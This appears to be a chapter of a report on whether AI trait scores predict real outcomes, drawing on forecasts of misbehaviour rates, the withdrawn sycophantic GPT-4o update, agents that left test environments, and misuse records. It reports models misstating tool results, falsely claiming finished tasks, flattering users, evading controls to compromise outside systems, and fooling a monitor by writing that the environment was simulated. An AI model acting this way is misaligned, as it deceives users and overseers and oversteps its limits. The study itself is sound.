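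The comparison slightly overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the six misses by the difficult prompts were ties, where the prompts predicted no change because no model gave an extremist reply to any of them. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times. Only four of the 13 large changes belong to GPT-5.4, the one release with blind forecasts. The simulation was right on all four and the difficult prompts on two.

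The forecasts were also fairly close in size to the actual rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, such as a forecast of 15 when the true rate was 10. Across 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

The table gives the rates for GPT-5.4's conduct and for one of the content categories, emotional reliance, in replies per 100,000.

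| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Reasoning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Claiming to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Claiming to have finished the task | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
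| Hiding uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using web search as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

The first row shows the method's most successful forecast. The rate of false statements about tools tripled from one model to the next, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%.

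### Comparison with the old model's rates

A correlation of 0.91 makes the forecasts look better than they are. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others in every model, so anyone who knew the old rates could have guessed which would be common. The published rates give a correlation of 0.88 between the forecast and actual rates for GPT-5.4, and 0.87 between its actual rates and those of the previous model, GPT-5.2.

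A more informative test is whether the simulation predicted the changes. Over the 20 categories, the forecast change from GPT-5.2 and the actual change correlate at about 0.4, or about 0.7 without the calculator row. Some of this correlation is automatic, because both changes are measured from the same old rate and share its errors. Still, the simulation seems to contain real information about what will change.

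Williams and colleagues had registered a prediction that the simulation would beat the assumption that nothing changes. It didn't (p = 0.66). They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the actual count. Because the rates are small, the difference between the two scores is approximately, per 100,000 replies,

actual rate × ln(old rate / forecast) + forecast − old rate

and a positive number means that the old rate did better. For false statements about tools this is

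206.8 × ln(65.0 / 198.2) + 198.2 − 65.0 ≈ −97

which is a large win for the simulation. But made-up facts give about +100 and the calculator category about +57, and the total over all 20 categories is about +65. Common misbehaviours dominate this score, so the verdict depends on very few categories. Without made-up facts, the simulation would have won.

That category also shows how easily such a result can shift. Williams and colleagues had registered GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7 because of a copying error. The simulation had looked better than the old rates in 12 of 20 categories (p = 0.20), but after the correction it was better in 11 and slightly worse on average. They found another error in the estimates from the difficult prompts, and fixing it weakened the simulation's advantage in that comparison too. They reported both corrections and no longer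 call the comparison with the difficult prompts confirmatory.

They also report that the simulation beat the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they picked the categories by their outcome. The old rate is bound to predict badly wherever the rate changed a lot, and before a release nobody knows which categories those will be. The simulation beat the old rates in three of the other nine categories.

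The largest miss was in the category the team calls calculator hacking, in which the model opens its web browser to do a sum and behaves as if it had searched for something. OpenAI's models began doing this with GPT-5.1, and the team found that its search for new misbehaviours would have caught the behaviour before that release. But for GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The old rate of 11.0 was too low by a factor of only about 3.

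To find the cause of the errors, the team had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. The users' messages were the same, so any difference from its actual misbehaviour rate had to come from the simulation. Most of the large errors came from the simulation, and without its flaws the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they ran the model through different software from the one that serves ChatGPT. They have since changed this.

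It is hard to say whether the change helped. In the system card (safety report) for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it couldn't fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the simulation had changed so much in between. The report's results from OpenAI's own programmers are more encouraging. In the simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of the programmers' real sessions found an increase of similar size. However, some of the simulated sessions came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so this wasn't purely a forecast from the old model's conversations.

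### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't repeat this work on OpenAI's private data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for letting their conversations be published. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the misbehaviour rates in those replies with the rates in real use.

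The correlation was 0.65. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the actual rate, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 typically meant an actual rate between about 1 and 110. This is imprecise, but WildChat is an unpromising source, because two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two messages from the user and 3% consist of a single greeting.

The most important result for trait scores is how well WildChat distinguished models. For each kind of misbehaviour, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models by their rate on WildChat and again by their rate in real use. The rank correlation averaged 0.57 over 18 categories. Unlike the overall correlation, this average can't be due to some misbehaviours being common in every model.

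WildChat did much worse on six categories connected with agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools), including false statements about tools and false claims to have finished the work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger in these categories than in the others. They also report an average error of 3.6 times for the eight conduct categories, which include these six, so the two figures can't be averages of the same kind. A few extreme misses may account for the larger one. Either way, the weakness is unsurprising, since people in 2023 mostly used ChatGPT to chat.

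### Agreement with the Petri audit

Sheahan and Carroll then used WildChat to compare companies. They collected replies from 15 models, made by four developers, to 10,000 prompts, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without giving it a list of categories. They compared the results with those from Petri, a tool from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Petri instead invents long conversations designed to draw out serious misconduct, such as deception or resisting oversight. For the 11 models with both scores, the two rankings correlated at 0.97, and 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models were in the same order.

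Sheahan and Carroll offer two interpretations without choosing between them. WildChat may measure a general tendency to behave safely that also governs behaviour when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up or agreeing to too much, in which case neither ranking gives much information about rare and serious misconduct.

Release dates might also explain the agreement, as age can in the ape studies, because both sets of scores show a similar trend over time. The agreement is also concurrent evidence. Neither score is a record of what the models did with real users, and Sheahan and Carroll had no such record for the other companies' models.

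An OpenAI model also judged OpenAI's models, which the researchers compare to marking one's own homework. They repeated the grading with another OpenAI model, o3, and got nearly the same order for all 15. Because both graders are OpenAI models, this only rules out a quirk of one grader.

### One grader for the forecast and the outcome

Throughout the method, GPT-5 graders with identical instructions produce both the forecast and the outcome, so any consistent mistake they make will appear in both. An ape's date of death, by contrast, does not depend on the people who rated the ape.

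Suppose a model misstates tool results in 20 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader also wrongly flags 200 honest ones. The forecast and the outcome will both be about 220, so the forecast will look accurate. If the next model misstates results twice as often, the measured rate will rise only to 240, a 9% increase that is easy to miss. The problem is worst for rare behaviours, because even an accurate grader checks so many replies without the behaviour that its false alarms can outnumber the real cases.

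Such mistakes happen. In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI traced a low score on one test of hateful content to requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow. The GPT-5.6 report warns that the grader for made-up facts is less precise than the others, and this category decided the comparison with the old rates.

Using the same grader before and after release makes sense for OpenAI, which wants to know whether its measured rates will go up or down. If the grader changed, the rates could not be compared. But with the same grader, a match between forecast and outcome is good evidence that the simulation resembles real use, not that the grader recognises dishonesty.

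The graders for conduct also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. They count a reply as presenting made-up facts as true only if the reasoning indicates that the information is false. A model that stopped writing this down would get a lower rate without becoming more honest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that on 54,218 simulated programming tasks, graders flagged 34 of Astra's replies for serious misbehaviour and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. It also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Some of the improvement could therefore come from graders seeing less evidence, although Astra also did better on tests that depended on its actions.

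The simplest remedy is to have people who don't know the forecasts read a random sample of real conversations. User reports would be another independent record, and OpenAI already collects conversations that users have flagged for factual errors. But users flag only the errors they notice, and public incident reports have a similar problem.

### What an honesty score would have to add

Simulated replies are samples of the behaviour they are used to predict, so an accurate forecast is weak evidence of a trait such as honesty. To be good evidence of a trait, a score would have to predict a kind of misbehaviour that it didn't already count. For example, judges might rate a model's honesty from conversations in which it gives ordinary advice and uses no tools, and researchers could then check whether the rating predicts false statements about tools after release.

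The rating would also have to improve on what developers know already. For one kind of misbehaviour, with one row of data for each model, researchers could fit

ln(actual rate) = a + b × ln(old rate) + c × ln(forecast) + d × (honesty score)

and see whether d is clearly negative, meaning that models rated more honest misbehave less than the old rate and the simulation would lead anyone to expect. OpenAI has published forecasts and outcomes together for three releases. With three rows and four unknown numbers, any score at all would fit perfectly, so this test has to wait for more models.

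Honesty is also a broad trait, so the previous section's arithmetic suggests matching it with a broad outcome. Seven rows of the table are about misleading the user: tools, background work, finished tasks, hidden uncertainty, real-world experiences, made-up facts and the calculator. The sum of their rates rose 22%, from about 909 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 1,113 for GPT-5.4, though one reply can count in several rows. A valid honesty score should therefore have been a little lower for GPT-5.4.

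The separate rows are harder to reconcile with a single trait. False statements about tools tripled while false claims of background work halved, and a single score can't be used to predict both. These models may have no general trait of honesty, but the tripling could also reflect greater tool use, because the rates are per reply and a model can only misstate a tool's results in a reply where it used a tool. If GPT-5.2 used tools in 10% of its replies and GPT-5.4 in 30%, the rates per reply with a tool would be 650 and 689 per 100,000, and the tripling would almost disappear. Those percentages are invented, but they show why the exposure for each behaviour should be the number of chances to do it. A fixed score also can't account for changes within a release. For a typical category, one model's rate varied more during its own release than it differed from the next model's, partly because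 OpenAI kept adjusting the system prompt.

A good honesty score should predict misleading replies better than sexual or violent content. If it predicted all three equally well, it would probably be measuring how carefully the developer had trained the model, which is close to Sheahan and Carroll's second reading of the Petri result.

Trait scores can add the most where the simulation is weakest. Old conversations can't show how a model will use a tool introduced since, or reveal behaviour too rare to appear in the sample. They also contain the old model's replies, which matters for behaviour that develops between a user and a model over many messages. Emotional reliance may be an example. Its rate was 12.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2, and the simulation forecast 10.6 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 32.1. If judges had rated GPT-5.4 as much warmer than GPT-5.2 before its release, that rating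 might have predicted the rise.

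## Incidents and compliance with misuse as criteria

Misbehaviour rates cover faults common enough to turn up in a sample of conversations. Rarer and more serious harm is recorded in other ways, such as a news story, a company's disclosure, the withdrawal of a model, or evidence that a criminal used one. Any of these could be a criterion for testing trait scores. These incidents matter more than most of the faults OpenAI counted, but they are harder to connect to a model's traits.

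### What incident records contain

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of harm involving AI. By 2024 its editors had catalogued more than 750 incidents from over 3,000 published reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). The incidents ranged from accidents with self-driving cars to discrimination by algorithms.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A legal document containing invented court cases counts as an incident if a lawyer files it. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on usually doesn't count, and neither does an error that stays inside a test. The editors don't establish whether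 each allegation is true.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, keeps a more automated record. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort about 1,000 AI-related news events a day into incidents (events that caused harm), hazards (events that plausibly could have), and unrelated events. The document reports about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one passage and 30 in another. The monitor is likely to treat articles published more than four days after an event as a separate event, so it may count a long-running story twice.

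These records are useful for testing trait scores mainly because they are independent of the scores. A journalist who reports that a chatbot invented court cases is unlikely to know how raters scored the chatbot for honesty. The records are less useful for identifying the model involved, because a report may name only a product, and Atherton and McGregor warn that a product can change substantially while keeping its name.

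Many incidents also have little to do with the model's traits. Atherton and McGregor distinguish misuse, in which a person uses AI to cause harm, from failure, in which the system does something harmful that nobody intended. A faked video in a scam is misuse even if the video generator worked as designed. A model that invents court cases is an example of failure, and models that scored low for honesty ought to do this more often. Researchers would have to pick out the relevant incidents before looking at the scores.

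### Why counts mislead without exposure

Suppose models A and B are equally safe, each causing one harmful event per million conversations. People use B 100 times as much as A, and journalists pay more attention to B because it is famous.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 1 billion |
| Harmful events | 10 | 1,000 |
| Share that journalists report | 2% | 10% |
| Expected incidents on record | 0.2 | 100 |
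| Recorded incidents per 100 million conversations | 2 | 10 |

If language models A and B cause incidents at the same rate per conversation, but B has 100 times as many conversations and each of its incidents is five times as likely to be recorded because B gets more attention, B will have 500 times as many recorded incidents as A. Dividing by the number of conversations removes the difference in use, but B still looks five times as dangerous because of the extra attention.

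Researchers who want to know whether a trait score predicts incidents could fit

ln(expected recorded incidents) = ln(conversations) + ln(share reported) + a + b × (trait score)

where exp(b) is how many times the rate of harm changes for each extra point on the trait. In the example, b should be 0. But suppose A happens to score one point higher than B for honesty. Researchers who leave out both conversations and reporting would conclude that a point of honesty makes a model 500 times safer. If they include conversations, they would still conclude that it makes a model five times safer. The share of events that journalists report is hard to measure, so this second error is harder to fix.

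Other industries publish how much people use their products or services. The AI Incident Database website gives the example of air travel, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Calculating that rate requires the number of miles passengers flew as well as a list of crashes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes estimating risks for insurance among the uses of incident data, but an insurer would also need to know how much people use a system.

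Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure. They add that wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language reporting are probably over-represented in the database. A company's total can also change without any new incident when editors merge two entries for the same organisation.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

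In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the release, so this is one of the few cases where people's earlier impressions of a model can be compared with what happened afterward.

The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI thinks several training changes combined to cause this by weakening the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One of the changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies.

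The update had generally done well in OpenAI's automated tests, including those of behaviour. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users.

Experienced staff had also spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the testers were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

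The roll-out finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from usage and feedback that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The testers' impressions resemble keepers' ratings because both are general views formed by spending time with the animal or model. The impressions also seem to have added information to what OpenAI already knew, since the other evidence pointed the opposite way. They came before the release, as a test of prediction requires.

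But this is weak evidence that a trait rating predicted an outcome. OpenAI published no scores, only a description it wrote after the withdrawal, when it already knew which doubts had mattered. The testers' main complaint was about style, so even a numerical score for it might not have measured sycophancy or agreeableness.

We also don't know how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out fine. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. If the withdrawn update was one of the five and testers had expressed doubts about exactly one, they would have had a one-in-five chance of picking the right update by guessing at random. If they had expressed doubts about all five, OpenAI could have learned nothing from those doubts.

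The update's withdrawal is a better criterion than users' approval. Users in the A/B test liked the update, so if approval had been the criterion, a score for agreeableness would have seemed to predict quality well. A test of sycophancy ratings needs an outcome other than whether users were pleased at the time.

Withdrawal is also a flawed criterion, because the developer decides on it. OpenAI has since promised to block releases based on qualitative impressions, even when A/B tests look good. This is probably good for users, but it makes the impressions harder to test. If updates that testers dislike never reach the public, nobody will find out which of them would have gone badly. Because all the released updates will have made good impressions, the impressions may seem to predict nothing. The same problem would arise if zoos gave extra check-ups to orang-utans with low ratings.

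A better outcome for this case would have been the rate of sycophantic replies in real conversations before OpenAI changed the system prompt. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so two days would have given plenty of conversations to count. Researchers could compare that rate across all updates, including those OpenAI kept.

### Agents that left their test environments

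In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a mistake in setting up the test environment left its models with internet access, although Anthropic had told them they had none.

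Anthropic later found a fourth incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions another that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. In all these cases, the models had fewer safeguards than released products.

These incidents are important outcomes because the agents harmed real organisations. Anthropic also published the number of runs it had searched, which incident records usually lack. It first reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found that six were involved in incidents, or about 4 in 100,000. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and ended up with seven runs, or about 1 in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, though it describes almost the same events. Anthropic needed to examine only 9.2 million of the transcripts closely,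 because the rest showed no signs of internet access. The rate should be calculated from the number of runs in which the incident could have happened.

Anthropic's pre-release tests gave little warning. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without them did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. It now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake. As with GPT-4o, evidence that people preferred the model outweighed a weak warning.

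After the incidents, Anthropic built two simulated tests of what it calls recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. The first was a hacking exercise that the model could complete only by breaking the rules. The second was a programming task that it could complete only by probing the limits of its test environment. The table shows how often each model did something severely harmful in the first test and tried to cross the environment's boundary in the second.

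| Model | In one of the four incidents | Hacking exercise | Crossing the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | yes (an early version) | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | yes | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | no | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | yes | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | no | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | no | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | no | 33% | 0% |

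The remaining incident involved a research model that has no score here. Mythos 5 stands out in the hacking exercise, but Anthropic designed that exercise to reproduce the incidents, so the result partly repeats what Anthropic already knew. The other two models with incidents scored lower than every model without an incident except Sonnet 5.

The boundary test matches the incidents better, since the three models involved rank second, third and fourth. But three models picked at random would rank that high or higher about one time in eight. The newest models score low on this test, and they probably also spent less time, or none, in the faulty environment before Anthropic stopped using it. Age may therefore explain the match, as it can for ratings of apes.

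The two tests also rank the eight models differently, with a rank correlation of exactly 0, although both are supposed to measure willingness to overstep limits to finish a task. Eight models are too few to show that the tests are unrelated, and Anthropic is cautious about how precisely the tests order its models. Still, anyone who wanted to use recklessness as a trait score would first have to decide which test measures it.

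It's also uncertain how much these incidents show about released products. OpenAI later measured how readily a model compromised other systems in the same kind of exercise, and found the tendency could fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt. In August, OpenAI (2026) wrote that tests with lowered safeguards measure a model's capabilities and don't show how it ordinarily behaves for the public.

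### Two kinds of misuse compliance

People use "misuse compliance" to mean two different things. One is how often a model helps when researchers send it a set of harmful requests they wrote. The other is a case in which a developer or the police discover after release that someone used the model to do harm.

Compliance with prepared requests is concurrent evidence, since researchers can score a model's traits and test its compliance in the same week. One advantage is that researchers know exactly how many requests the model received, so if it helps with 15 of 500, its compliance rate is 3%. But the requests are chosen by researchers, not real criminals. Released models may also differ too little in compliance for a trait score to predict anything, because developers have already trained and tested them on similar requests.

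A model's behavior in such a test may not match its behavior in ordinary use either. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

Confirmed misuse is the outcome people care about, and it happens after a model is scored, but it is poorly recorded. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals' use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe it is. Like the incident databases, a list of known cases doesn't count attempts that failed or went unnoticed.

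Compliance with misuse could test ratings of deference more directly than ratings of any other trait. A model that stays within the user's request and withholds judgement should be more willing to help with a harmful request. If judges scored deference from ordinary conversations without harmful requests, a link between those scores and later compliance with misuse would be good evidence that the scores measure a general tendency.

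Agreeableness is harder to test this way because an agreeable person is both helpful, which suggests doing what the user asks, and sympathetic, which suggests protecting the victim. Either complying or refusing could fit the trait, so researchers would need to commit to a prediction before the test. The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that warmth may not matter much, since models they trained to sound warmer refused harmful requests about as often as before.

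Honesty scores should predict compliance with misuse only weakly, because a model can answer many harmful requests without misleading its user. This makes them a useful comparison for deference scores. If honesty scores predicted compliance as well as deference scores did, neither score would seem specific to its trait.

### What blurs the link between traits and misuse

**Filters.** Developers often run separate programs that check requests and replies and block the harmful ones. What a misuser gets depends on both the model and the filter:

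harmful replies delivered = attempts × share the model complies with × share the filter misses

Suppose model A complies with 10% of harmful requests and its filter misses 5% of the harmful replies. Model B complies with 2%, but its filter misses 50%. If each model receives 10,000 harmful requests, A delivers 10,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 50 harmful replies and B delivers 100. A deference score that correctly ranked A as more deferential would seem wrong if it were judged by the amount of misuse, because B has twice as much.

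Anthropic checked its three main incidents against the filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, and found that the filters would have blocked all three. The same model with the same traits could therefore have had an incident or not, depending on whether a filter was on.

People who want to misuse AI can move to whichever product helps them most. If 18,000 of the 20,000 attempts in the example went to B, it would give 180 harmful replies and A would give 10, so B would look 18 times worse instead of twice as bad. Dividing by the number of attempts would fix this, but dividing by the number of conversations would not. Even the rate per attempt could mislead, since people who keep trying the product that helps less may be more skilled than those who leave. And if anyone can download a model and run it privately, its developer may never see the attempts.

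A developer finds more incidents if it searches its transcripts for them, so a company that never searched would have a cleaner record. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and the two affected organisations it initially reached had not noticed anything.

Discovery can also be slow. In March 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. An early version of the same model had entered other organisations' systems during a test in January, and Anthropic discovered this only in August. METR's statement about public use was not wrong, because that incident happened in testing, but the delay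 shows that a few weeks without known incidents can rule out little.

Criterion contamination can also occur when a model's own writing affects whether an incident gets recorded. Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, and the system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the environment was a simulation, and the monitor, which is also a language model, accepted this. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

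When a problem appears, developers change the model or its surroundings. OpenAI altered GPT-4o's system prompt within days, and Anthropic has fixed or removed many of the training tasks in which it found bad behaviour. These are good responses, but they interrupt the follow-up. Researchers should end a version's record on the day of the change and start a new one with a new trait score. If a developer retires a model for a newer one, researchers should treat the retired model as censored.

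### Comparing the outcomes

The table compares the candidate outcomes by the same requirements as ratings of animals, along with how much each matters.

| Outcome | Time order | Independence | Exposure | Importance | Trait it could test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour rate after release | Score can come first | Developer's own graders count | Number of replies known | Mostly minor faults | Honesty |
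| Withdrawal of a model | Score can come first | Developer decides, perhaps using the ratings | Known to the developer | High, but few cases | Agreeableness, where it becomes sycophancy |
| Incidents in public databases | Score can come first, if the version is known | Good, since reporters don't know the scores | Missing | Often high | Honesty, for failures such as invented sources |
| Incidents that developers disclose | Score can come first, but discovery may take months | Depends on how hard the developer looks | Occasionally published | High | Recklessness |
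| Compliance with prepared requests | Measured at about the same time | Researchers choose and judge | Known exactly | Indirect | Deference |
| Confirmed misuse after release | Score can come first | Depends on who detects it | Attempts mostly unknown | High | Deference |

The most important outcomes are generally the most poorly recorded. For now, misbehaviour rates remain the most practical test of a trait score. Public incidents are worth adding despite gaps in the records, because the developer doesn't decide which ones journalists report. Compliance with prepared requests is best used as an early check, because a deference score that can't predict it is unlikely to predict real misuse.

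### What developers would have to release

Outside researchers can't fill most of these gaps themselves. They can score a model's traits on the day it comes out, but only the developer knows how people use it, what the filters stop and when something changes. Developers would need to publish:

- the trait scores and testers' impressions for every version, including versions they decided not to release, with the dates
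- the dates of changes to the model, the system prompt and the filters
- the number of conversations and of runs with tools, split by broad type of use
- the number of misuse attempts they detected, and in how many of them the model complied before a filter acted
- the number of transcripts they searched for incidents, how they searched, and the result even when they found nothing
- the reasons for withdrawing a model.

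Most of these are counts and dates, so developers could publish them without releasing anyone's conversations. Some would be awkward to publish, because a company that honestly reported attempts to misuse its models would look worse than one that stayed silent. Common reporting rules would reduce this problem. Regulators could also demand records that companies would rather keep private. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Union may open investigations into incidents at the two companies as early as December 2026.

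Someone outside the company would also need to check the counts. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate how its models behaved in the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to its transcripts and employees for at least eight weeks. Anthropic's own account changed as it learned more, which is a good reason for outside checks. In July it called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, but by September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way. A researcher who relied on the first account would have left the incidents out of any test of recklessness.

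## How many subjects and events a prediction test needs

Even if developers published all of those counts, a sound trait score could fail to predict misbehaviour, just as a sound rating of an ape can fail to predict its death. The study may be too small, the outcome too rare, the ratings inconsistent, or the subjects too alike. Researchers can work out how much each problem matters before they collect any data.

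### Counting deaths instead of animals

Statistical power is the chance that a study finds a clear link when the link is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. In a survival study, power depends on how many animals die, not on how many the researchers follow. *Sample-size calculations for the Cox proportional hazards regression model with nonbinary covariates* (Hsieh and Lavori, 2000) reports simulations in which censored subjects, those not observed to die, added no power. A study of 100 chimpanzees with 45 deaths therefore has about as much power as a study of 1,000 with 45 deaths.

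For a rating in standard deviations, the number of deaths needed is

deaths = 7.85 / (ln(hazard ratio))²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to pass the usual 5% test, and the extra 0.84 raises the chance of passing from 50% to 80%. A study that tests six traits in each of two sexes makes twelve comparisons, and correcting for them raises the 7.85 to 13.7.

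| True hazard ratio per standard deviation | Deaths needed, one test | Deaths needed, twelve tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 25 | 43 |
| 0.66 | 45 | 80 |
| 0.80 | 158 | 276 |
| 0.90 | 707 | 1,238 |

The orang-utan study had 25 deaths, so it could reliably detect only a hazard ratio of about 0.57 or stronger. Its result converts to about 0.58, very close to that limit. To reliably detect a ratio of 0.80, the researchers would have had to wait until 158 of their 172 rated orang-utans had died.

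The chimpanzee study had 187 deaths, but the researchers analysed males and females separately and put all six ratings into one model. R Documentation's *Sample Size Calculation for Cox Proportional Hazards Regression with Nonbinary Covariates* corrects for overlap between ratings by dividing the number of deaths needed by 1 − R², where R² is the share of the variation in one rating that the other ratings account for. If males died at the same rate as females, about 75 of the deaths were male. But the confidence interval that Altschul and colleagues report for male agreeableness is as wide as 43 deaths would produce if that rating were unrelated to the others. Overlap between the ratings probably accounts for much of the difference.

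With that much information, a study would detect a true hazard ratio of 0.80 at the 5% level only about 31% of the time. The estimate has to be 0.74 or lower to be significant, so any study that did detect the effect would exaggerate it. The published 0.66 may therefore overstate the effect, and a replication planned around it could easily fail. If the true ratio is 0.80, a second study with 45 deaths would miss it about two times in three.

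### Rare outcomes and the case of shelter dogs

A rating can be related to an outcome and still poorly predict what any one animal will do. Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a test sorts individuals. Sensitivity is the share of subjects flagged among those who have the outcome, and specificity is the share not flagged among those who don't. The table shows the results for 1,000 subjects when both are 80%.

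| Base rate | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged subjects with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 5% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 1% | 8 | 198 | 4% |

The test is equally good in every row. When the outcome is rare, there are simply many more subjects to flag by mistake.

Many animal shelters test dogs before offering them for adoption, for instance by pulling at a dog's food with a fake hand, and some put down dogs that growl or bite. Patronek and Bradley (2016), in *No better than flipping a coin*, argued that such tests can't identify dangerous dogs well enough to justify putting dogs down.

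Patronek and Bradley had no good figures for the sensitivity and specificity of shelter tests, partly because shelters can't ethically rehome dogs they consider dangerous just to see what happens. They borrowed figures from tools that predict violent crime in people, with a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 36%. For the base rate they used 16%, the highest of four survey estimates of how many dogs show aggression that worries their owners. Of every 100 dogs, 69 would then fail the test, and only 15 of those (22%) would cause problems in a home. If sensitivity and specificity were both 85%, which Patronek and Bradley consider wildly optimistic, 52% of the dogs that failed would cause problems. For bites that lead to a medical visit, which about 1.3% of dogs inflict in a year, the borrowed figures give 2%.

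Comparing the tests to a coin toss understates how informative they are. If a shelter tossed a coin to choose dogs, 16% of the chosen dogs would cause problems, the same as in the whole shelter. If it used a test, 52% would. The test is still a terrible basis for putting dogs down, because the shelter would kill almost one harmless dog for every dangerous one.

Patronek and Bradley also cite a Dutch-language team's test of 330 privately owned dogs, of which 28.5% had already bitten someone. Sensitivity was 84%, specificity was 81%, and 64% of the dogs that failed were aggressive at home. With the same sensitivity and specificity in a shelter where the base rate is 16%, 46% of the dogs that failed would be aggressive at home. A failed result can therefore be much less reliable in a shelter where staff have already removed known biters than in a study that includes many of them.

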